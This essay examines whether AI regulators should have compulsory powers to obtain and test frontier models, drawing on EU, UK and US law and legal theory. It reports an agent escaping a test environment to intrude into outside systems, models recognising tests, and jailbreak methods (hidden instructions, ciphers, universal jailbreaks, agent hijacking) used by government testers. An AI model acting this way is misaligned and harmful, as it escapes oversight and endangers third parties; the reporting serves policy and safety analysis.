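# Whether AI regulators should have compulsory powers of access and evaluation

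## Duties on developers and powers for regulators

A compulsory power is legal authority to require information or access, with a penalty for refusal. In AI regulation, the term covers a public body's authority to demand a company's documents, test its models and place evaluators on its premises. The body may also have authority to act on what it learns, up to keeping a model off the market. The debate concerns a handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the most capable models they build. Most AI rules set out these companies' duties, but a law can define those duties in detail while barely defining the regulator's powers.

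### Models, evaluations and audits

A general-purpose AI model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, such as drafting text, writing software or operating a computer. The EU's 2024 AI Act defines it in part as a model "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", according to European Commission guidance. Training stores what the model learns in numbers called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. The company that builds the model is its developer, which EU law calls a "provider".

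A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, defines it as a model whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. Under this definition, an unchanged model can stop being a frontier model because its rivals have improved.

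Governments want to test these models because the people who know most about a model's dangers work for the company that sells it. The dangers include models helping with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and models acting outside their operators' control. Developers compete on capability and speed while deciding how much precaution is enough, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. What officials learn can also matter well beyond the company. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, obtained access. Within a week it published a warning that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure previously thought secure, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

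Testing only the products on sale would miss models that developers run internally before release or never release. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model set to carry out tasks on its own, broke out of a closed test environment during an evaluation and intruded into outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face. It used two OpenAI models, one of them an internal prototype that no test of a public product would have examined. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, adding that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the evaluation. Because the harm came out of an evaluation, a regulator that runs its own evaluations takes on the same risk.

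An evaluation measures what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might set it two hundred hacking exercises and count how many it completes, or try to coax it into answering a dangerous request that it ought to refuse. An audit is an outside check of a company's systems, practices and claims against a standard. Auditors would want to know whether the company ran the hacking exercises before release, as its policy promised, whether the results reached the executives who approved the launch, and whether the security around the weights is as strong as the company claims. An audit may include evaluations. It may also include what Brundage and colleagues call verification, the confirming of a single claim, such as the amount of computing power that went into training. (They use "evaluation" more widely, for measuring organisations as well as models.)

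A company can do well on tests of its models and badly on audits of its practices, or the reverse. A developer may guard its model's weights carelessly even if the model fails every hacking exercise, and even flawless procedures do not prove that a model is safe. Test results before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models have become better at recognising when they are being tested. Audits vary in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. In January 2026 they judged the top two infeasible, including the level at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

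A regulator is a public body that applies legal rules to companies and can act against those that break them. Some government testers are not regulators. The British government set up one of them, AISI, in November 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department both test models by agreement with developers. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is a regulator.

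### The difference between a duty and a power

A rule that developers must assess catastrophic risk imposes a duty, while a rule that the regulator may obtain and test a model grants a power. The EU's AI Act contains a version of each. Developers of models "with systemic risk", meaning those capable of large-scale harm, must assess and reduce that risk. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office "may conduct evaluations" of a model, and the European Commission may request access to it, including its source code.

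According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) identified claims, privileges, powers and immunities as the four basic components of rights. In his 1913 table of legal relations, reproduced by Pomona College, one party's right corresponds to another's duty, while one party's power corresponds to another's liability, meaning that the power's holder can change the other party's legal position. A developer subject to Article 92 has such a liability, because it acquires a new duty to open its model when it receives a valid request for access.

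In the European Union, developers' duties took effect a year before the regulator's powers to enforce them. The obligations applied from 2 August 2025 to models that developers put on the market from that date, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In the meantime, the office received information from developers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The EU also sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The delay shows that a regulator without compulsory powers can be kept waiting, but it is weaker evidence that such powers would have produced access sooner. Anthropic agreed less than two months before the powers took effect, so the prospect of enforcement may have helped bring about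 the agreement.

A regulator can also use a power when nobody has broken a duty. Under Article 92, the AI Office can act on either of two grounds. One is doubt about a developer's compliance, and the other is the need to investigate systemic risk, which does not require the Office to suspect a breach. The second ground is useful because the rules may lag behind the hazards, but it is also the feature most likely to worry a company that believes it has complied fully with the law.

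Legislators have so far agreed more readily on duties for developers than on powers for regulators. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage risk. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, also emphasized duties. Its sponsors' summary, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. An audit requirement gives an outside auditor access to the company, but whether government officials can also get access depends on a separate provision.

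### The powers in rising order of intrusion

1. Ask for documents. The regulator sends a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, which the European Commission publishes with a short summary, the request must specify its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. What comes back is the company's own account of itself.

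2. Question staff. Interviews reach things that nobody wrote down, such as a test that a manager cancelled or an objection that an engineer raised before launch. Brundage and colleagues list staff interviews among the kinds of access that auditors should have. Article 92 deals with access to the model and makes no provision for them.

3. Query the model. With black-box access the regulator can send inputs and read outputs, usually through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which one program uses another. This is roughly what a paying customer has, though a regulator may need more favourable terms. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, the Commission may require a developer to switch off logging that would let it watch the tests.

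4. Inspect the model's internals. White-box access extends to the weights and to activations, the intermediate values that the model computes while it works. The same regulation allows for access to weights, to the infrastructure that hosts the model and to its internal state during use, and access may go as far as anything the developer's employees have. Here the security stakes jump, because a leak of the weights is a leak of the model.

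5. Station evaluators. A resident evaluator works inside the developer on a continuing basis and can follow decisions as people make them. The AI Office is still exploring the idea. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, it invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", in which independent outsiders receive employee-like access to models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. How long they should stay and what they may publish are among its open questions.

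6. Order changes. The regulator tells the developer to comply with a rule it has broken, or to add a safeguard.

7. Stop a release. The regulator keeps a model off the market, restricts it or has the developer withdraw it. An interim measure does this temporarily, before an investigation is finished. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, no order can call the copies back.

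The first five powers gather information and the last two change what the developer does. Within each group, the powers are ordered only roughly by how much they burden the developer. A demand for three years of internal messages may burden a company more than a week of queries to its model, and an order to repair one filter burdens it less than an inspector stationed in its offices. A regulator does not always have to use the powers in order. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the European powers over documents, evaluations and corrective measures as designed to escalate in sequence. This is true when the AI Office is checking compliance, because it may evaluate a model for that purpose only if the documents prove insufficient. Article 92 imposes no such condition when the Office is investigating systemic risk.

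All seven are compulsory only if refusal carries a penalty. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that in the European case, refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own", whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous.

### Existence, trigger, user and check

Arguments about regulation often confuse whether a power exists with what triggers it, who uses it and who checks its use. An executive who fears that officials will search a model without cause is objecting to the trigger. A security engineer who fears theft of the weights may care chiefly about who handles them and where. A civil-liberties lawyer may accept the trigger and the handling arrangements but still want a court or some other independent body to be able to overturn the decision. Any of the three might support a power in some form, but they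 would have little basis for judging a bill that settles only whether the power exists.

Article 92 and its implementing regulation address all four questions, at least on paper. The power exists, and it can be used when information about compliance is insufficient or to investigate systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office uses it after consulting a board of member-state representatives, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. There are also checks on the power. Each request for access must give its legal basis and reasons, developers may object that an expert lacks independence, and before any fine the developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing to the preliminary findings and may ask to see the file. The Commission itself runs most of these checks, so they constrain how it reaches a decision more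 than they subject the decision to review by an outside judge.

The four answers also don't necessarily follow from a body's technical skill. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded in July 2026 that AISI had built world-class technical capacity but still relied on companies' cooperation and had no link to regulatory action. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a commentary addressed to the British prime minister, oliritchie makes the same complaint more bluntly, saying that AISI cannot make a company engage with it and could only advise if it found a serious risk.

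### The position in December 2026

The European Union has compulsory powers in force. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Requests for information are the mildest of these powers, and the Commission has reminded companies of the strongest. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers this remark new because it was tied to specific incidents.

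The United Kingdom relies on developers agreeing to testing. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended this voluntary approach but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, but California has a state law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines the choices the state faces in implementing it. In the week OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, members of Congress put forward the FRONTIER Act, a Senate bill on testing models before deployment, and a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Another bipartisan group published an outline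 for AI safety legislation in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). The executive branch has acted on its own authority, issuing an order in June 2026 for "voluntary" government previews of new models and, ten days later, a directive concerning Anthropic's models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats both as signs that access to frontier models is becoming a matter of national security.

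## The argument for stating a regulator's powers in law

The imbalance between duties and powers is part of a wider pattern in AI governance. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, observes that most of the work concerns substance, meaning the limits that law should place on AI, and that the legal machinery for generating and applying rules gets less attention. Hadfield's examples of such machinery include a register of frontier models, and a power of inspection would be another. The argument for writing that power into law has four steps:

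1. A public authority has only the powers that law confers on it.
2. Developers hold most of the evidence of whether they comply with their duties.
3. So if the law imposes a duty without a power of inspection, only the companies under the duty can check it.
4. A power that the law states is also a power that the law limits.

The first three steps speak to people who distrust companies, and the last to people who distrust regulators.

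### An authority has only the powers that law confers

Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the Union may act only within the powers that its member states have conferred on it. Article 13(2) applies the same rule to each EU institution, as a practice note from Lexis+ explains. The European Commission therefore cannot give itself a right to inspect AI companies, however useful inspection would be, and has that right because the AI Act grants it.

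The EU's Court of Justice recognises implied powers, which derive from an express power or from the treaties' objectives, according to EUR-Lex's *Implied powers*. Officials who enforce a duty might similarly claim whatever access they need to do so, but the claim gets harder to sustain as the access gets more intrusive. A company facing a fine for withholding its model's weights would ask which provision required it to hand them over, and citing the law's general purpose would be a poor answer.

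American law reaches a similar result in two steps. The Constitution, as the Cato Institute summarises it, gives the federal government delegated and enumerated powers. A federal agency then has no power to act until Congress confers it, as the Supreme Court held in Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC (1986). Unless Congress grants it that power, CAISI cannot penalise a developer that declines to be tested.

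Even without an AI statute, the executive branch has broad powers under older statutes written for other purposes. Leicht, in *Send Them In*, expects that after the next incident someone in the White House will want to know what is going on inside a lab. Officials might then impose export controls on models again, or compel information through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Leicht doubts that either would address the underlying problem. If Congress does not write an inspection power into law, the realistic alternative, at least in Washington, may be the use of a power whose limits Congress set for a different purpose.

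### Developers hold most of the evidence

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues observe that the organisations building frontier systems have significant access to the information needed to manage those systems' risks, and propose that the organisations report it to government, industry and civil society. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, arguing that the public currently relies on large developers to find out what the most advanced models can do. They expect this to continue for the foreseeable future, even under robust regulation and with far more independent auditors than exist now. They concede that this reliance "may be disturbing, for obvious reasons".

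Testing a model would not uncover all of this evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine three cases that black-box access to the public product would not reveal: a developer guards a powerful algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign adversary steals it, another developer secretly abolishes an internal safeguard against such failures, and a company runs a powerful model in-house to make money on the financial markets.

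A regulator can sometimes learn about harm without the developer's help, from other companies or from whistleblowers. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI took responsibility for it. But a regulator can't rely on these sources, because they depend on somebody noticing the harm or taking a personal risk.

A harder problem arises when a developer has never run a test, because a demand for documents cannot produce results that don't exist. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if the law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a perverse incentive not to look for those properties. This strengthens the case for letting a regulator run tests as well as read reports. It is also a reason not to make the regulator's powers depend on what the developer has chosen to find out.

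### Without inspection, companies check themselves

Suppose a developer publishes a plan, as the law requires, and promises in it to test before each release whether the model can help with biological weapons. One model is late, so a manager skips the test and the company says nothing. The company has broken its promise and perhaps the law. A regulator that can only read what the company publishes would have no way of finding out.

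Proposals for new legislation often leave the regulator's powers unspecified. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's published blueprint for a federal framework and observed that the obligations it lists form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. The obligations that depend on these prerequisites include evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, the requirements meant to show whether a developer's account is true.

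Campaigners want Congress to go further than disclosure. On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow, and asked Congress to empower the government, "not AI companies", to set mandatory, binding and enforceable safety standards. They also asked for independent evaluations of models before deployment, including internal deployment, and for audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently".

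These groups are campaigning for a result, and they cite the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts without giving details. They also demand slightly less than the argument here requires. The power to set standards is different from the power to demand documents or test a model, and the signatories do not specify who should have the power to do those things. Somebody must have it if the standards are to be enforceable. Whether voluntary testing could do the same job depends on its record so far.

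The argument shows that some outsider needs compulsory access, but it takes a further argument to show that the outsider should be a public official. People other than regulators can sometimes compel a company to open its files. A private auditor can do so if the law requires audits, and someone who sues the company can do so through discovery, the stage before trial at which a court makes each side hand over evidence.

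### A stated power is also a limited one

People who fear regulators also have a reason to want regulators' powers stated in law, because a provision that grants a power has to describe it, and the description limits it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a framework for federal law proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the regulator normally act through published standards. The government could depart from them only when they had not kept pace with an imminent threat, and its action would be subject to prompt judicial review. Without a provision like this, officials facing such a threat would have to improvise, and developers would have to guess at their rights.

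In a minimal sense, a constitution is a set of norms that create and structure government power and possibly define its limits, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Constitutional theorists have long argued over whether creating that power or limiting it matters more. The same question arises, on a smaller scale, when a law states a regulator's powers.

In *Federalist No. 51*, one of the essays written to defend the proposed American constitution, James Madison argued that a government needs both powers and limits on them, and that the powers come first. Citizens need a government because they are not angels, and officials need controls for the same reason, so "you must first enable the government to control the governed", and after that "oblige it to control itself". A statute that gave developers elaborate rights of appeal but gave the regulator no power to inspect them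 would limit the regulator without first enabling it to regulate.

The American legal theorist Stephen Holmes holds that the two tasks help each other. In *Passions and Constraint* (1995), he argues that limited government can be more powerful than unlimited government, because a constitution that restricts officials' arbitrary powers can help the state focus on specific problems and mobilise resources for them. Regulators would plausibly benefit in the same way. An official who must state the purpose of a request before sending it has to work out what question the documents are meant to answer, and a company may be more forthcoming if it knows that the law restricts how its secrets can be shared.

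Holmes argues in *Can Constitutions Think?* that constitutions should assign power as unambiguously as possible, because nobody can hold a decision-maker to account without knowing who had the right to decide. He also argues that they should separate the power to make mistakes from the power to correct them, since people hate to admit their own errors but are happy to point out those of others. Both points apply closely to regulators. The European arrangements assign power clearly but separate these two powers less well, because the Commission runs most of the checks on its own requests until a case reaches the EU's courts.

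Nick Barber's *The Principles of Constitutionalism* (2018) puts more weight on enabling the state. According to Urbina and Recabarren's summary in *Book Review* (2020), Barber contrasts negative constitutionalism, which demands limited government, with a positive kind, which seeks a state strong enough to work for its people's good. Endicott, in *The Purpose of a State*, agrees that checks on power come second, because they matter only once a constitution has created institutions with power to be checked. Urbina and Recabarren think this underplays the danger of tyranny. People protest when a strong leader tries to take control of the courts because they fear authoritarian rule, and that fear is hard to explain with a theory built on the efficient working of the state. Similarly, an AI developer may accept that an inspection is efficient and still object to officials reading its internal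 messages.

Waldron (2010), in *Constitutionalism*, criticises defining constitutionalism by restraint alone, and separates three ideas that this definition tends to run together. Limited government has a narrow scope, restrained government may have a wide scope but must not do certain things, and controlled government answers to someone, above all to the voters. A limit would confine an AI regulator to the largest developers, a restraint would forbid it to copy model weights off the premises, and control would oblige it to answer to a legislature for its actions. A bill could contain any one of these without the others. Waldron also objects that the emphasis on limits plays down a constitution's role in establishing democratic authority.

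Others defend the older emphasis on limits. Sanders (2022), in *The Constitution Is a Charter of Limited Government*, writes that Americans have a constitution to establish a federal government "but more importantly to limit" it, and the states as well. The Cato Institute complains that written limits have not held, and that since the New Deal the Supreme Court has turned a list of enumerated powers into effectively unlimited ones. If that can happen to a constitution, a few clauses in a technology statute offer little protection. This is the best argument against the idea that stating a power limits it, since the words restrain officials only if a court or a legislature insists on them. It is still a poor reason to leave the power unstated, because officials can stretch a borrowed power too.

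Theorists who favour strong institutions disagree about emergencies. One of Endicott's principles, against legalism, is that state institutions should not stick to the law if doing so would bring disaster on the community. Holmes takes nearly the opposite view, pointing out that emergency-room doctors follow protocols most closely when a crisis is most confusing, because protocols reduce errors made in haste. Americans for Responsible Innovation propose an emergency power that combines elements of both views. Officials could act outside the standards, but a judge would soon review what they had done.

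### Three conditions for supervision

Even a well-limited power may not be worth creating. Peter Wills proposes a test in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. Supervision, in this sense, gives officials both the power to gather information and significant discretion over how to use it. Bank supervisors, for example, read internal documents, interview employees at all levels and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. Wills would allow supervision only under three conditions:

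- No other approach to regulation can achieve the objective.
- The objective matters more than the risks of giving public servants discretion.
- Supervision could in fact achieve the objective.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions. The condition about importance is the easiest to grant if one accepts that frontier models could cause catastrophes, but Wills acknowledges that many of the risks, especially the most serious ones, are speculative. Wills treats this as a reason for supervision, because supervisors can watch a risk without imposing rules on it in advance. The drawbacks of discretion are less speculative. Wills lists arbitrary decisions, uncertainty about how to comply, excessive deference to industry, excessive zeal, and the attraction for hackers of an agency that holds companies' secrets.

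Other industries that use supervision offer some evidence on whether it could work. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that builds on Wills's work, draws on banking and nuclear power. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The essay estimates that three to six American companies are at the AI frontier, so teams of the same size would need between 45 and 120 people in total. An agency of that size would be small, but hard to staff at public salaries.

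The comparison with banking and nuclear power is less reassuring about what supervisors would measure. Banks have an agreed metric called Value at Risk, and nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor core might be damaged, but there is no agreed measure of how safe a model is. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* treats this as a reason to prefer flexible supervisors to fixed rules. That is fair, but the lack of a measure is also a reason to doubt that supervisors would recognise a dangerous model. Access does not guarantee candour either. Financial firms must keep business conversations on channels that supervisors can read, but employees can still talk privately in person.

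The necessity condition is the one most open to dispute. Wills has to show that no other form of regulation would do, which is a large claim when few countries have tried the alternatives. It is easier to defend for some powers than for others. Wills has in mind supervisors who could delay a deployment, require modifications or revoke a licence. A legislature might decide that it doesn't need those powers yet but can't do without the power to ask questions. The LessWrong essay points out that even asking involves discretion, because an official who may demand more than the standard reports must choose what to demand. But a legislature hands over much less by letting officials choose their questions than by giving them discretion over products.

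### Liability, disclosure and certification as alternatives

Dean Ball, who has also worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has drafted a bill that needs no supervisor. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would have Congress declare that tort law, under which people sue those who carelessly harm them, suits fast-changing technology better than static regulation or licensing. Courts ask whether a company took reasonable care in the circumstances, and the answer can change as the technology does. The risk of being sued gives the developer a financial reason to find its own faults, and no official stands between a company and its customers or can use that position for political ends.

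The draft would support the lawsuits by requiring any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over 36 months to publish a safety and security framework. The framework would set out how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what results would make it stop training or deployment, and which named executives are accountable. It would have to cover catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as foreseeable risks of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, such as through a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Companies could redact trade secrets and security details from the public version, but they would have to describe and justify the redactions and keep a full copy for five years.

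The draft contains no new power to test models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would enforce the publication duties by treating a breach as an unfair or deceptive practice. It would use its existing powers, which include compulsory demands for documents and testimony. Lawsuits rely on discovery. So Ball's scheme, perhaps the most carefully drafted alternative to supervision, still depends on outsiders being able to compel evidence, though under general laws and mostly after something has gone wrong.

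The main weakness of liability is that it applies only after harm has occurred. A court can make a company pay damages, but they would do little to repair the harm of a pandemic, and the threat of a judgment larger than the company's assets deters it no more than the threat of bankruptcy. Wills argues that society-wide risks, such as misuse of a model to develop weapons, are difficult to address through traditional liability. Disclosure has a different problem, which is that readers cannot tell a false statement in a published framework from a true one until somebody checks. The FTC could investigate, but it would need a reason to do so and staff who could understand what they found.

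Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also proposes a middle course between the market and a supervisor. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers who opt in. In return, the developers would get protection from tort liability when their customers misuse a model. Rewarding companies for accepting inspection might produce more cooperation than threatening them with fines. But the developer with the most to hide has the least reason to volunteer, and the liability protection would weaken the lawsuits on which Ball's draft bill relies. The government would also need some authority over the certifiers, which raises the same question of whether to state its powers in law.

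The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. In a section headed "The Regulatory Impulse", Koonin's Hoover Institution working paper describes calls for oversight, mandatory testing and approval before release as a predictable institutional response to capable models. Yet Ball and Ramakrishnan hold that the chief task of regulation for now may be to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. An advocate of supervision could say the same. The two sides disagree about whether published frameworks and lawsuits would produce that understanding in time. They might for risks that unfold slowly and leave identifiable victims, but they probably would not for a model that a company uses only internally.

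### Regulators' competence and the ageing of rules

A regulator with strong powers and little understanding could burden companies with pointless requests, or pass a dangerous model and so give the public false confidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a "dearth of technical expertise" in government, and expect regulators in this field to remain short of time, attention and competence. Wills answers that supervision builds expertise, because officials learn about a company by following it closely. He adds that the chance to make decisions in the public interest may attract people whom government cannot pay at market rates. Britain's AISI supports this answer only in part, because it recruited its testers without compulsory powers. A country may therefore be able to build competence before it legislates.

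Fixed rules can also fall behind the technology. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending longer on each question rather than mainly through a larger training run. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. They propose applying the law to companies that spend more than, say, $1 billion a year on frontier research, since companies change more slowly than models.

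The example counts more against one way of deciding who falls under the law than against a power to investigate. A rule about which models are dangerous has to be right about the technology, but officials with the power to ask questions can use it to help discover that the rule is wrong. The policy proposal *Radical Optionality* relies on this difference when it recommends that governments acquire the authority to gather information as soon as possible, among other steps that would increase their capacity without creating significant barriers to innovation.

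Even so, wording that keeps a power useful as technology changes can also weaken its limits. A right to inspect "the model" might not cover a system in which hundreds of small models work together. A right to inspect "anything relevant to safety" would cover that system but would hardly restrain officials. A legislature can ease the problem by describing the object of inspection broadly and setting strict requirements for purpose, written reasons and review, because those requirements don't depend on how anyone builds a model. It could also give the power an expiry date, so that officials would have to justify it again.

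### Private charters

Companies also write rules about oversight. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, because training may have left a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Anthropic also sets some limits on the overseers. Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and the company says it has internal mechanisms meant to prevent its own official channels from training or deploying Claude in harmful ways.

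The argument for stated powers applies only partly to Anthropic. The company needs no grant of authority to control a model it built, so the rule that officials may do only what the law allows has no counterpart here. The worry about evidence still applies, because Anthropic holds the records of how well its internal mechanisms work. Its constitution gives no outside body a right to inspect those records, and only law could create a right that the company could not withdraw.

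## What voluntary access has given governments so far

Anthropic and several of its rivals already let governments test their models under voluntary agreements. Wills's first condition allows supervision only where no other approach would achieve the objective, so a compulsory power is hard to justify if these agreements give governments the information they need.

### Testing by agreement

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing power. Its researchers test how much a model could help with a cyberattack, how well its safeguards hold, whether it behaves as its developer intended, and whether it could copy itself or evade control.

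AISI began testing models before their release in the winter of 2023–24. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AISI's list of its posts. It agreed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. It has also continued to work with Anthropic and OpenAI, and AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes these collaborations as voluntary.

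CAISI works in much the same way. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model would do for someone who had got past its filters. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

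CAISI has completed forty evaluations, which is a respectable number. But the count excludes any model that a developer never offered, so it doesn't measure what share of models CAISI has tested.

A developer that refuses either institute access faces no legal penalty. The institute can say publicly that it lacked access, or wait for the release and test the model as a customer would. It can also test models whose weights anyone may download, which requires no one's permission. AISI tested two such Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their hacking skills matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Governments can therefore be surest of testing models that are some months behind the ones they worry about most.

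### Faults found and fixed

Voluntary testing has had its clearest successes with safeguards. Anthropic gave both institutes successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen what users send to Claude and what Claude sends back. The testers got past them by hiding instructions inside other text, disguising requests in ciphers, and finding universal jailbreaks, single techniques that defeat a model's safety rules across many kinds of request. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, Anthropic responded by changing the system's architecture as well as adjusting particular filters.

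CAISI also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. In certain conditions, an attacker could take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. The testers combined ordinary software flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. A formal proceeding would be unlikely to move that fast, though a company could still fix a fault while the proceeding was under way.

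Two years of testing by AISI show gradual improvement in AI safeguards. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* reports that AISI's testers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak and now need longer, though they could still get round the safeguards of every system they tested. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in its pre-release evaluations.

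AISI's most influential test was probably the one behind its April 2026 warning about Anthropic's Mythos. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and security experts widely cited its findings. AISI had no power to demand the model, and such a power probably would not have produced the findings any faster.

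In all of these examples, the company wanted to know about the problem. A flaw in a filter is embarrassing and often cheap to fix, and a government team that finds one is helping the company for free. Much of the evidence about what changed also comes from the companies' own accounts. The record is a poor guide to what a developer would do with a finding that called for delaying a profitable release by three months.

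### The September request

In September 2026 AISI lost access because the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico reporting summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies".

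Anthropic had already held back its Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations while the company worked with the US government to widen access. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access but could do little else about it.

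According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US administration had withdrawn the request and that American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the president. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. AISI had needed less than a week to report on the first Mythos, so a gap of that length could easily cover the whole period in which a warning before release would be useful. The reversal restored only the developers' freedom to share their models, and AISI still has no right to receive them.

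The episode shows that voluntary access is fragile. It is weaker evidence that a British power of compulsion would have preserved access. A statute might have given Anthropic a respectable reason to refuse the White House, or it might have caught the company between incompatible demands from two governments, and the US government had more ways to hurt it. Britain could not have threatened to keep Mythos 5.1 off the British market, because Anthropic was not offering it there. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) recognises the difficulty, noting that American and Chinese firms, which are outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

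### Withheld evidence and late notice

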